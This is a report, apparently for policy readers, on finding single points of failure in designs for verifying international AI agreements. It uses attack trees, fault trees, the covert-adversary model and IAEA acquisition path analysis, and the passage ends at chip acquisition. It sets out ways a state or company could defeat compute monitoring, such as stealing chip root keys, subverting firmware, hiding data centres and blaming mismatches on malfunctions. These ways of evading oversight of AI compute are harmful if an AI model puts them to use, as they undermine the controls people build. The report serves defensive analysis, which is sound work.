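# Finding single points of failure in AI verification designs with attack trees, fault trees and dependency maps

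## What AI verification systems rely on, and how one failure can defeat several checks

AI verification means checking whether a state or company keeps to agreed rules about the AI systems it develops and uses. Interest in it comes mostly from the prospect of an international agreement. If two rival states each promised to test their most powerful models before releasing them, neither could keep that promise for long without a way to check whether the other was keeping it too. Computing is the natural thing to check because training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, and chips are easier to track than algorithms, which fit on a disk, or electricity, which every factory uses.

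Most proposals combine several checks so that the arrangement still works if one fails. This requires the checks to fail independently. Two monitoring devices from the same supplier may share a flaw, and two teams who rely on the same unchecked report may repeat its errors, so a single failure can defeat both checks. Safety engineers and security analysts have worked on this problem in other fields for decades, and their tools (attack trees, fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, dependency graphs) apply just as well to a treaty design that exists only on paper.

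### Provers, verifiers and declarations

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It calls the party whose computing is under scrutiny the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover may be a company or a government. The Verifier may be a rival government, or an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) addresses the hardest case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies, so that a domestic chip designer, cloud provider and AI developer may all be part of the deception.

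Verification begins with a Declaration. The Prover reports which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for, down to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training and usage data, the code and some intermediate results. The Verifier then checks that the report is true and complete. Since this material is among the most valuable an AI company owns, Baker and colleagues assume that the Verifier never simply receives a copy. Instead, tests run on hardware that both sides have reason to trust and reveal little more than a verdict. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

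### Four subgoals and six layers

Starting from a framework that the IAEA uses, Baker and colleagues break the job into four claims for the Verifier to establish:

- 1A: declared uses are accurate, meaning that the Prover really did the training or other work it reports.
- 1B: declared uses have the required properties, for instance that a model passed its safety tests.
- 2A: declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
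- 2B: there are no hidden clusters, including large numbers of chips scattered over many sites.

Each of the four claims rules out one way of cheating. A Prover can lie about a training run, declare a forbidden one and hope nobody notices, run a secret job in a known data centre, or build a secret data centre. If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation took place, although in practice the Verifier will not be fully certain of any of them.

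A verification layer is a set of similar checks, one for each subgoal, that could verify compliance on its own if fully built. Baker and colleagues find six. The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and signed certificates recording what the chip computed. Two more layers put separate devices around the chips. Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cluster's cables. Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, from which the Verifier estimates how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence activities, which all rely on it being hard to keep a large group of people silent.

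Every layer has a known weakness. Chip security has a poor record; Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component. Taps can keep only samples of the data, because even a link between servers can carry enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Sensor measurements have margins of error large enough that a modest amount of secret work could go undetected. Interviews and whistleblowing depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

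In mid-2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a Prover could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research had made substantial progress. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the same month, found that verification in data centres looked possible within a few years, given serious effort. Prototype work has followed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic. The gateway serves subgoals 1A and 2A but does not cover hidden sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, describes in its *Summary* (2026) a classifier that recognises AI training from a chip's power and memory use. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification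 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips.

These mechanisms do not yet make up a system that a state could deploy. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a May meeting of more than a hundred specialists, describes many of the approaches as not yet ready to deploy at scale. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms varied in maturity and needed testing. The closest example to a deployed system comes from export control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its own verification tool, to stop chips from reaching restricted countries. Because the vendor does the checking, a rival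 state would have little reason to accept this arrangement in a treaty.

### The weak-link argument

A Prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the four subgoals. Baker and colleagues infer that a rational cheater will choose the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so the regime as a whole is about as strong as that subgoal. If p stands for the probability that the Verifier detects a violation of a given subgoal, then

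P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ), where the subscripts a and β stand for A and B.

In an invented example, a regime scores 95 per cent for accuracy, 95 for required properties, 90 for undeclared use and 40 for hidden sites, so it detects violations 40 per cent of the time. Only a better search for hidden sites would raise that rate, because better safety tests or taps would not change it.

Baker and colleagues note that this holds only if the Prover's top priority is minimising the risk of detection, with no practical reason to accept a greater one. If a hidden data centre is the safest route but costs too much, the Prover may prefer to take its chances in a declared facility, and the regime is then more likely to detect the violation than the formula predicts. They also leave out combinations of small violations, such as a little secret work in declared clusters plus a few hidden chips.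 The combined risk could be lower or higher than at any single subgoal, depending on how the detection probabilities are correlated. To allow for this, they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower, for example at half of what counts as a large-scale violation overall. The argument also assumes that the Prover can estimate the probabilities, which is one reason to keep some details of the checks secret, as they suggest elsewhere in the paper.

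Protection at each subgoal depends on how well its layers of checks work together. Cankaya argues that a Prover that must stay hidden has a much harder task than an open attacker, because it has to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. The arithmetic supports this if the layers are independent. For example, if three layers guard one subgoal and each misses a violation one time in five, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

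If the three layers share one part, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the Prover has subverted it, the chance of escape rises sevenfold to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent. Adding a fourth layer that contains the same part lowers it only to 5.2 per cent. Past a certain point, spending more on layers barely reduces the chance of escape until somebody deals with the shared part.

### Parts that layers share

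Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and the adverb deserves attention, because their own account contains several overlaps.

The clearest shared dependency is the trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides secure. The Verifier supplies and guards the machines, and the Prover controls what information leaves. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the open problems for network taps, and they expect the sensor layer to need them too. Chips on site could do the analysis instead, but they are harder to vet. The on-chip layer may also depend on a trusted cluster, since one option for checking the logs that chips produce is to send them there. A Verifier could therefore pay for three technical layers and get all three results from the same cluster. One scheme from the Oxford Martin School has the same dependence, since it calls for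 verification hardware in data centres plus a mutually verified data centre to run the computations.

Technical checks against hidden sites can depend on human ones. Compliance-locked chips are designed to block forbidden work, so a secret data centre full of them would in principle be useless. But the Verifier first has to find the factories that make chips, and perhaps older clusters without the lock, probably through informants, intelligence and satellite images. Baker and colleagues therefore treat these chips as only partly redundant with the other ways of finding hidden sites. If intelligence misses a factory, the lock offers no protection against the chips made there.

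Subgoals can also depend on each other. To decide from sensor readings whether a data centre did secret work, the Verifier compares the total computing done with the amount that declared jobs account for, which assumes the declarations are accurate. One defence against forged training records is that the Prover has too little spare computing to forge them, which assumes there is no secret work. An error in one of these checks can therefore support an error in the other.

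Designers can save effort by sharing even more components between mechanisms. Many mechanisms need secure hardware, operating systems and key management, so Baker and colleagues hope that shared problems will have shared solutions. This is sensible engineering, but each shared solution is also a new common dependency. The human layers have a common weakness too, since a small, well-vetted and closely watched group of conspirators could frustrate whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence together. Keeping the group that small would be hard for now, since the published credits for GPT-4 alone name 287 contributors, but automation may reduce the number of people a project needs.

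Layers can also protect each other. Tampering with a chip design takes engineers, who may report it, so a whistleblower programme makes the on-chip layer harder to defeat. Cankaya makes "no single chain of trust" a design requirement. Each tap is built from several simple devices from different supply chains, and computers belonging to each side repeat the analysis and must agree before any result leaves. This removes the need for one chip that everybody trusts, but the taps, the air gaps and the analysis all still depend on the guards and inspectors who confirm that the devices are genuine and correctly wired.

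### Single points of failure and four ways to look for them

A single point of failure is one component, person, key or assumption whose failure alone defeats the whole design. Failure includes theft, sabotage, accidental malfunction and, for an assumption, being false. Whether something is a single point of failure depends on the unwanted outcome being considered. For example, the failure of a tap might stop the Verifier from detecting secret work in a declared data centre, but it would not affect the Verifier's ability to find a hidden data centre.

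Designers can choose to concentrate security in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares designs for metering the work of AI chips. One design places a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world, which is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure. Another spreads the job over thousands of small blocks inside the chip, each of which checks a licence before letting the chip work. These blocks still share a single point of failure if they all accept licences signed with the same key, because a thief with that key can satisfy every block. The paper still favours the enclosed processor for high-assurance international use, so designers would have to protect its single point of failure because they could not remove it.

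Analysts have several established ways of finding such points:

- An attack tree starts from an adversary's goal and works down through the steps that could achieve it.
- A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down through the combinations of failures, deliberate or accidental, that would produce it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction, taking each component in turn and asking how it could fail and what would follow.
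- A trust-dependency graph is a diagram of what each check relies on, and what those things rely on in turn.

### An example design

A hypothetical design makes these methods easier to compare. In this example, a Prover has declared one data centre and the work it does there. The worry is that the Prover is also training an undeclared model, which would violate subgoal 2A.

Three layers monitor the site: chip attestation, network taps and current sensors. In chip attestation, each AI chip signs a report on the software it is running. The Verifier accepts the signature because its trust in the chip's key rests on a root key that the vendor holds. The network taps fingerprint the data that passes between servers. The current sensors record the power supply's pattern over time, and software compares it with a reference recording for the declared work. One trusted cluster analyses the data from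 both taps and sensors, and one team inspects both kinds of device. All three layers use the same cryptographic library, which checks the signatures on chip reports, computes the fingerprints of network traffic and authenticates the sensor readings. Undeclared training goes unnoticed only if the Prover defeats all three layers at once.

Seven basic events, failures that the analysis does not break down further, can contribute to that outcome.

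| Event | What happens | Defeats attestation | Defeats taps | Defeats sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | A thief obtains the vendor's root key | yes | no | no |
| F | An attacker subverts the chips' firmware, their built-in control software | yes | no | no |
| L | The shared cryptographic library has an exploitable flaw | yes | yes | yes |
| T | The Prover defeats the network taps | no | yes | no |
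| D | The Verifier calibrates the sensors with a false reference recording | no | no | yes |
| C | An attacker compromises the trusted cluster | no | yes | yes |
| I | The Prover compromises the inspection team | no | yes | yes |

Event D is plausible. The Verifier needs to know what pattern honest work produces on a current sensor, and Baker and colleagues mention, as one option, having the Prover derive that pattern by modelling its own workload. If nobody checks the model, the Verifier is comparing the sensor readings with the Prover's own account of what they should be.

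The design is simpler than any real one would be. Each event either happens or doesn't, and if it happens it defeats a layer completely, whereas a real flaw in a library might compromise signatures but leave fingerprints intact. The design also omits whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which might still catch a Prover who beat all three layers. Under these simplifications, L is a single point of failure, but finding which combinations of the other six events would also let the training go undetected requires a tree.

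## Choosing the failure to analyse and the adversary to assume

A fault tree or attack tree has a single unwanted outcome, the top event, at its root, so the analyst has to choose it before drawing anything else. "Verification fails" is too vague because it could mean that a cheater escaped detection, that the Verifier accused an innocent state, or that a company's model weights ended up abroad, and each of these has different causes.

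A usable top event also includes a minimum size for the failure. Cankaya does not set one for AI treaties, but asks readers what scale of covert evasion would matter and whether a cheater would need several secret training runs to defeat an agreed slowdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working without regular authorisation, with the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A threshold like this shortens the analysis. If a laboratory needs a full day to unlock one chip, it needs 27 years to unlock 10,000, so the analyst can probably leave that attack out.

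### Three top events

Three top events matter most for AI verification:

- Missed violation: the Prover does prohibited work on a large scale, and the Verifier does not find out in time to respond.
- False accusation: the Prover keeps to the rules, but the Verifier concludes that it cheated.
- Leaked secrets: the Prover's model weights, training data, code or customer data reach the Verifier or somebody else through the verification equipment.

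The Prover is usually responsible for a missed violation, and the Verifier is the main suspect in a leak, so Cankaya treats both sides as hostile states with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. A bug may be enough to cause a false accusation without any attacker.

The trusted cluster can contribute to all three in different ways. In Cankaya's version, at least three computers must agree before a verdict leaves the room: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each re-runs a sample of the declared work.

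To hide a violation from this cluster, the Prover has to make every computer return the same false verdict. It could attack them one by one or find a flaw that they share, so Cankaya wants them built from independently sourced parts with little common code. However, a single faulty computer is enough to block the verdict and start an investigation, which is the first step towards a false accusation. Adding a fourth computer therefore makes missed violations less likely but false alarms more likely.

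Leaks are harder still to prevent, because machines that the Verifier controls work directly on the Prover's secrets inside the cluster. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter there, whereas in the main data centre it may be enough to hold hidden communication below some thousands of bits per second. A malicious computer in the cluster could leak one bit at a time by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which prevents a verdict in a way the Verifier can see. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate. Each additional cluster would also be another place from which secrets could leak.

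In the example design, the compromise of the trusted cluster (event C) is a single point of failure for a leak, because whoever controls the cluster can read what the Prover sends there. It is not a single point of failure for a missed violation, because chip attestation still works.

The rule for combining alarms matters as much as the equipment. Take again three independent layers that each miss a violation one time in five, and suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month. The table compares two rules the Verifier might adopt.

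| Rule for declaring a violation | Chance of missing a real violation | Chance of a false accusation in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer raises an alarm | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| At least two layers raise an alarm | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Under the first rule, each layer is a single point of failure for false accusations. The second rule removes that problem, but the Prover then has to defeat only two of the three layers, and event C alone does that. A design can therefore have no single point of failure for one top event and several for another, with the same hardware.

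### Smugglers, covert projects and states

The list of plausible basic events also depends on who is trying to cause them. A smuggler, who diverts chips past export controls, mainly needs the chips to work at their destination, so licences and location checks are the obvious targets. The smuggler has no reason to enter a declared data centre, so an analyst who considered only smugglers would find nothing wrong with the example design.

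Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine non-state project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such groups could use commercially available tools to read secrets from a chip's power consumption, or disturb its voltage so that it skips a security check. They would have to choose which chips to attack, because these attacks take effort on every chip.

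The need for secrecy also limits cheating companies. In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. It could tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. They compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to wrongly pass emissions tests.

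A state could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating verification. It may also help design or manufacture the verification equipment, and could then plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could not open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor added in the design or at the factory is a more serious threat because it affects a whole production run.

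States can also make separate events depend on each other. If the chip vendor in the example design is in the Prover's own country, the government can order it to hand over the root key and sign altered firmware. One order causes both R and F, and attestation provides little protection. The example instead assumes that the Prover is a state that buys its chips from a foreign vendor and wants to cheat in secret. The top event is that the Prover trains a large undeclared model in the declared data centre without detection.

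The words "in secret" matter because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, verification has to deal only with hidden cheating. If a state breaks the treaty openly, everyone already knows. Verification equipment therefore has to show signs of tampering but need not survive it. Enforcement is more demanding because a state could openly put thousands of experts to work on chips designed to stop working when their owner breaks the rules, then exploit any flaw they found across its whole fleet. Cutting a tap's cable is therefore close to admitting a violation under a verification treaty, but it could be a successful attack on an enforcement system.

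### The covert-adversary model

Cryptography has a precise model of a cheater who needs to stay hidden. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Earlier protocols were mostly designed for one of two adversaries. The first follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, which is too optimistic an assumption for many settings. The second will do anything, and protecting against it makes protocols slow. Aumann and Lindell added an intermediate type, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but weighs the gain against the risk of getting caught. They think this describes much of the behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy.

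They measure protection by the deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and up to 1. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The requirement depends on p because no protocol could guarantee catching an adversary in half of all runs if it cheats in only 1 per cent of them.

Random checks deter cheating. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several encrypted versions of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check that they are correct. A cheater who corrupts one version escapes only if that version stays closed. The other party therefore catches the cheater two times in three with three versions, and nine times in ten with ten.

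Cankaya applies the idea to treaties as a rule about incentives. If q is the probability of detection, C the cost to the cheater of exposure and G the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

q × C > G.

At a detection probability of 20 per cent, the penalty for exposure has to be more than five times the gain the cheater hoped for. This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even after exposure, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting a bank robber keep the money. They also define a stricter version in which an exposed cheater gets nothing. In that version, the condition relaxes to q × C > (1 − q) × G, so at a detection probability of one half, the penalty has to exceed the gain instead of twice the gain. Both cases can arise under a treaty, because a state exposed halfway through a training run may lose the model, while one exposed a month after finishing still has it.

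Repeated checks help the Verifier less when the same weakness can defeat all of them. If weekly checks each have an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeds within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94 per cent. But a Prover that can exploit the shared cryptographic library in the example design can escape detection every week in the same way. Cankaya adds that a state could rehearse attacks on replicas of the equipment and use only those that work reliably.

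### Blaming a malfunction

Deterrence also requires that exposure has consequences, but a cheater may be able to pass off an anomaly as a fault. Cankaya gives the example of a cryptographic fingerprint that fails to match. The cause might be a secret workload, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or analysis software that misjudged an unusual case. The expected penalty shrinks if Provers can dismiss such findings as malfunctions, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the Verifier treats each one as a treaty violation.

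An adversary could pass off a violation as a malfunction, because large computing clusters malfunction often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report on training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day. Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Most such interruptions would not produce a mismatch in a verification check, but they make a malfunction a believable explanation for one.

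Cankaya's sampling formula shows how far the excuse reaches. If a fraction p of records is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, then

P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 3,000 checks, the Verifier has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record when one in a thousand is false. If a bug causes one honest record in a thousand to fail to match, the Verifier has the same chance of finding at least one mismatch at a site where nobody cheated, so a single mismatch would be very weak evidence of cheating.

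The objection is weaker when violations are large. If one record in twenty came from secret work, 3,000 checks would find about 150 mismatches, compared with about three from bugs. But the Verifier has to know the normal error rate to make this comparison, and the Prover has some influence over how reliable its own equipment is. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false positives before relying on it, and to agree on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. Those steps are still an open question.

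Aumann and Lindell's definition rules out the same difficulty by requiring a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it almost never labels an honest party a cheater. Otherwise, a real cheater could blame an anomaly in the protocol. All honest parties must also agree on who cheated.

Even then, the victim may be unable to convince anyone else. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this drawback keeps covert protocols out of many practical settings. In *Calling Out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed a remedy in which the honest party receives a certificate that it can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party.

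Cryptography can give these guarantees because it deals with messages that a party either did or did not sign. A treaty could use such certificates to show that a Prover submitted a record that contradicts its earlier commitment, but they would help little with an odd reading from a current sensor. So the three layers in the example design differ in how much their alarms prove as well as in how often they miss a violation.

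### Published threat analyses

Several authors have catalogued attacks on AI verification, though they differ in what they aim to protect and from whom. In an early example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, from satellite images to reports by the chips themselves, each with a way to evade it. A state could evade energy monitoring by putting its data centre inside a power plant, and remote sensing by building underground or concealing the cooling. They hope that the methods will cover each other's weaknesses, but a single move may defeat more than one method. A power plant already gives off a lot of heat, so a data centre inside one might escape infrared satellites as well as energy monitoring. The paper's table of evasion techniques lists this move only under energy monitoring.

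The proposals in RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance, by Kulp and colleagues, included chips that drop to 1 per cent of their normal performance when a licence expires, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The report found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 chip, which were designed for cloud customers sharing a machine, did not protect it from physical attack. It called for more research on chips in an adversary's possession.

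Petrie and Aarne's appendix is broader. It names six kinds of attack:

- exploiting flaws in firmware
- exploiting badly specified rules, so that the system misclassifies a workload
- physical tampering
- backdoors from design or manufacture
- secret changes to how a cluster is connected
- attacks on the infrastructure that authorises chips, such as the theft of a key

The appendix then considers four situations: domestic oversight, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and the defence of AI systems against outsiders. It is good at connecting attacks with the people who might carry them out. It treats security as adequate if most adversaries would lose more than they gain by circumventing it, including losses caused by inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. But it does not identify which of the six attacks would also weaken those outside checks.

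Petrie's off-switch paper has the most detailed countermeasures. One table covers attacks on the chip, such as reusing an old licence or cutting into a circuit, and another covers attacks on the outside system that issues licences. The second table includes stealing and deleting authorisation keys. Someone who deleted every copy of the keys could disable the chips for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But those backups also give a thief more places to look, and this conflict is easy to overlook when each attack has its own row.

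Petrie suggests using several different designs for the security blocks in each chip, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. In one variant, however, several blocks would still share a component that supplies the high voltage they need to record each licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers include protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. The countermeasures must share the same space, so a chip may not have room for all of them.

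The newest analysis concerns company records instead of chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing, classify how much of it goes toward making AI more capable, and publish the result after an outside audit. They identify seven attacks on this process, and their diagram places five at the logging stage and two at the classification stage. They worry most about the latter two, the use of external computing and the misclassification of capabilities work, because a company under pressure to meet a target could drift into them without explicitly deciding to deceive. Their adversaries include dishonest executives and groups inside the company that operate without its leaders' knowledge.

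Dean and Larsen judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong adversarial pressure. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the limit being verified. The post accompanying the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a cap of 15 per cent on computing for capabilities research. If the error means six percentage points of all computing, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The estimate also applies only to companies under audit, and a state that controls both the company and the auditor could hide much more.

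The basic scheme also has a shared dependency, because the company's published totals and the sample of projects it describes to the public come from the same log. If a workload never enters the log, it is missing from both, so the sample cannot reveal the error in the totals. An auditor would need an independent count of the chips and their activity to notice the omission.

| Analysis | What it examines | Adversary | Form |
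|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten verification methods | A state hiding training or data centres | One evasion entry per method |
| Kulp and colleagues | Licences and networking limits on chips | An owner with physical access | Discussion of each mechanism |
| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee processors and secure enclosures | Companies, states and outside attackers | Six attack types, four situations |
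| Petrie | Off-switches and the licensing system | A billion-dollar covert project; a state as the harder case | Two tables of attacks and countermeasures |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Twenty hardware mechanisms | Companies, non-state groups and states | Weaknesses by mechanism, attacks by tier |
| Dean and Larsen | Audited reports of computing use | Executives and groups inside a company | Seven attacks placed on a process diagram |

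Lists and tables are a sensible way to collect attacks and check that each one has a countermeasure, but they are poorly suited to finding single points of failure. For that, an analyst needs to know which attacks defeat two mechanisms at once, and these works rarely include that information. Petrie's table, for instance, treats a compromised supply chain as one attack on the off-switch. If the same factory also makes processors for the network taps, the same compromise could defeat a second layer. A table about one chip would not show this, because it depends on the design of the treaty.

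None of these threat analyses is an attack tree or a fault tree. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) comes close to the first level of one. In it, a cheater can either deceive the auditors about computing they can see or use computing they cannot see. Baker and colleagues' four subgoals divide the problem similarly. A full tree would break each option down to particular keys, devices and people, so that an analyst could see which ones appeared on several branches.

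## Tracing the routes to covert training with acquisition path analysis

The top event in the example design concerns one declared data centre. A Prover that finds this site too well guarded could train its model elsewhere, so the analyst also needs a list of the other ways to obtain a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors have made such lists for decades using acquisition path analysis. They trace each sequence of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, then identify the steps at which an inspector could notice.

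### How the IAEA maps the routes to a weapon

The IAEA used to work mainly from checklists. From the late 1980s, its Safeguards Criteria listed what inspectors should do at each type of nuclear facility and how often. The checklists were based on an analysis of how states might divert material, but they didn't give the purpose of each activity. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) admits that inspections came to focus on completing the list. The checklists also focused on declared facilities. Listner, Canty and colleagues trace the later reforms to the failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*.

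Under the newer approach, the State-level concept, the IAEA considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Its analysts start from the physical model, an IAEA reference work that describes the materials and processes that could lead to weapons-usable material and lists signs of each process. They pick out the processes a particular state could carry out and join them into paths. A path counts as plausible if the state could use it to obtain enough material for one bomb within five years. The analysts consider only the material and do not judge whether the state wants a weapon.

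The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path has four steps:

1. The state diverts uranium from the conversion plant.
2. It makes the uranium into targets at a secret facility.
3. It irradiates the targets in the declared reactor, which produces plutonium.
4. It separates the plutonium at a secret facility.

Each step gives the inspectors a technical objective, such as detecting misuse of the reactor, and they choose measures to meet it, such as inspections, material accounting or a search of open sources. The IAEA wants more than one measure per objective where possible so that it can compare costs and stay flexible, but neither purpose requires the measures to fail independently.

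Inspectors cannot pursue every objective equally hard, so the IAEA ranks the objectives by how capable the state is of following the path, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors could detect the step, and how many paths the objective covers. A step that many paths share is an efficient place to put inspectors, but if the check there fails, all of those paths become easier.

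Several weak checks along a path can together give a much higher chance of detection than any one of them. The Safeguards Criteria use detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of the four steps, and the chances were independent, they would notice at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If they had no chance of finding the two secret facilities, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent.

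### Turning the paths into a graph

Listner and colleagues turned this reasoning into a calculation. In their graph, each node is a form of material, such as spent fuel or plutonium, and each edge is a process that turns one form into another. The four kinds of edge are diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, secret processing and undeclared import. If a state has no enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the edges for misusing such a plant but keeps the edge for enriching uranium in secret, because any state might try that.

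Experts grade each edge from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the edge's length, and a path's length is the sum of the lengths of its edges. Software lists every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material, shortest first. The long paths stay on the list because a state might choose a slow, expensive one that nobody watches.

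The inspectors' side of the graph consists of non-detection probabilities. If β₁, β₂ and so on are the chances that the inspectors miss each step, the chance that they miss the whole path is

β = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ.

Listner and colleagues then treat the choice of path as a game. A state that follows a path can expect a payoff of

d × β − b × (1 − β),

where d is the value of succeeding and b is the cost of exposure. They set d at 1 for the shortest path and reduce it in proportion to length, so a path twice as long is worth 0.5. The inspectors choose which objectives to pursue, and the software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. The equilibrium may tell the inspectors to vary their objectives at random, so that the state cannot know which steps they are watching.

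The weakest input is the chance of detecting activity at undeclared sites, which Listner and colleagues call an unsolved task. They suggest four ways to estimate it. The simplest borrows the figure for declared facilities, where a full set of measures misses about 10 per cent of violations, but they concede that nobody could validate this. The second counts past successes and failures, but few violations are known. The third combines the error rates of each stage of intelligence work, if somebody could estimate them. The fourth uses Bayes' theorem to update a starting probability as evidence comes in.

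The multiplication also assumes that the inspectors' chances of detection at each step are independent. If one informant or one set of records supports the checks at several steps, the formula understates the chance that inspectors miss the path.

Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tested the method on a hypothetical state in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*. Its one prominent trial on a real agreement is *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016), in which Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues applied it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, using the text of the deal and open sources as input. They judged the model useful for path analysis and proposed improvements. This is modest support, because the developers were testing their own method and a model can represent the terms of a real treaty without having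 accurate detection probabilities.

### The dispute over equal treatment

A method that tailors inspections to each state invites complaints of bias. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a study from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes a tense debate among IAEA member states that surfaced in 2012 and was at its height until 2014. In September 2013, several governments questioned the state-level concept at the IAEA's board and asked for clarification. The agency held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014, then published its supplementary document.

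Much of that document is a defence against charges of subjectivity and unequal treatment. The IAEA says it will consider only six factors specific to a state, all of them factual:

- the type of agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its own accounting system
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there
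- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience in the country

It also promises uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and no new legal obligations. Some of the factors are still open to argument, because cooperation is harder to measure than the number of reactors. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the IAEA had updated its 53 existing state-level plans by 2016, so the dispute did not stop the approach.

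Listner and colleagues hoped a formal method would allow "differentiation without discrimination", because anyone could reproduce the calculation. But the grades still come from experts, and the Bayesian version needs a starting probability that a given state is cheating. Giving every state the same starting probability would be fair, though they admit it would hardly be realistic.

Acquisition path analysis could be politically harder to apply to AI than to nuclear material. The IAEA does the full analysis only for states that have placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, have voluntary agreements that cover selected facilities, and the IAEA analyses only the paths that start at those facilities. Tracing every route to a forbidden model in both countries under an AI treaty would therefore require more of them than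 nuclear safeguards do.

### Obtaining the chips

The corresponding path for AI is to obtain chips, house and power them, and then run the training. A Prover could obtain chips by diverting them from legitimate trade, leaving some of its existing stock out of the Declaration, or renting them.

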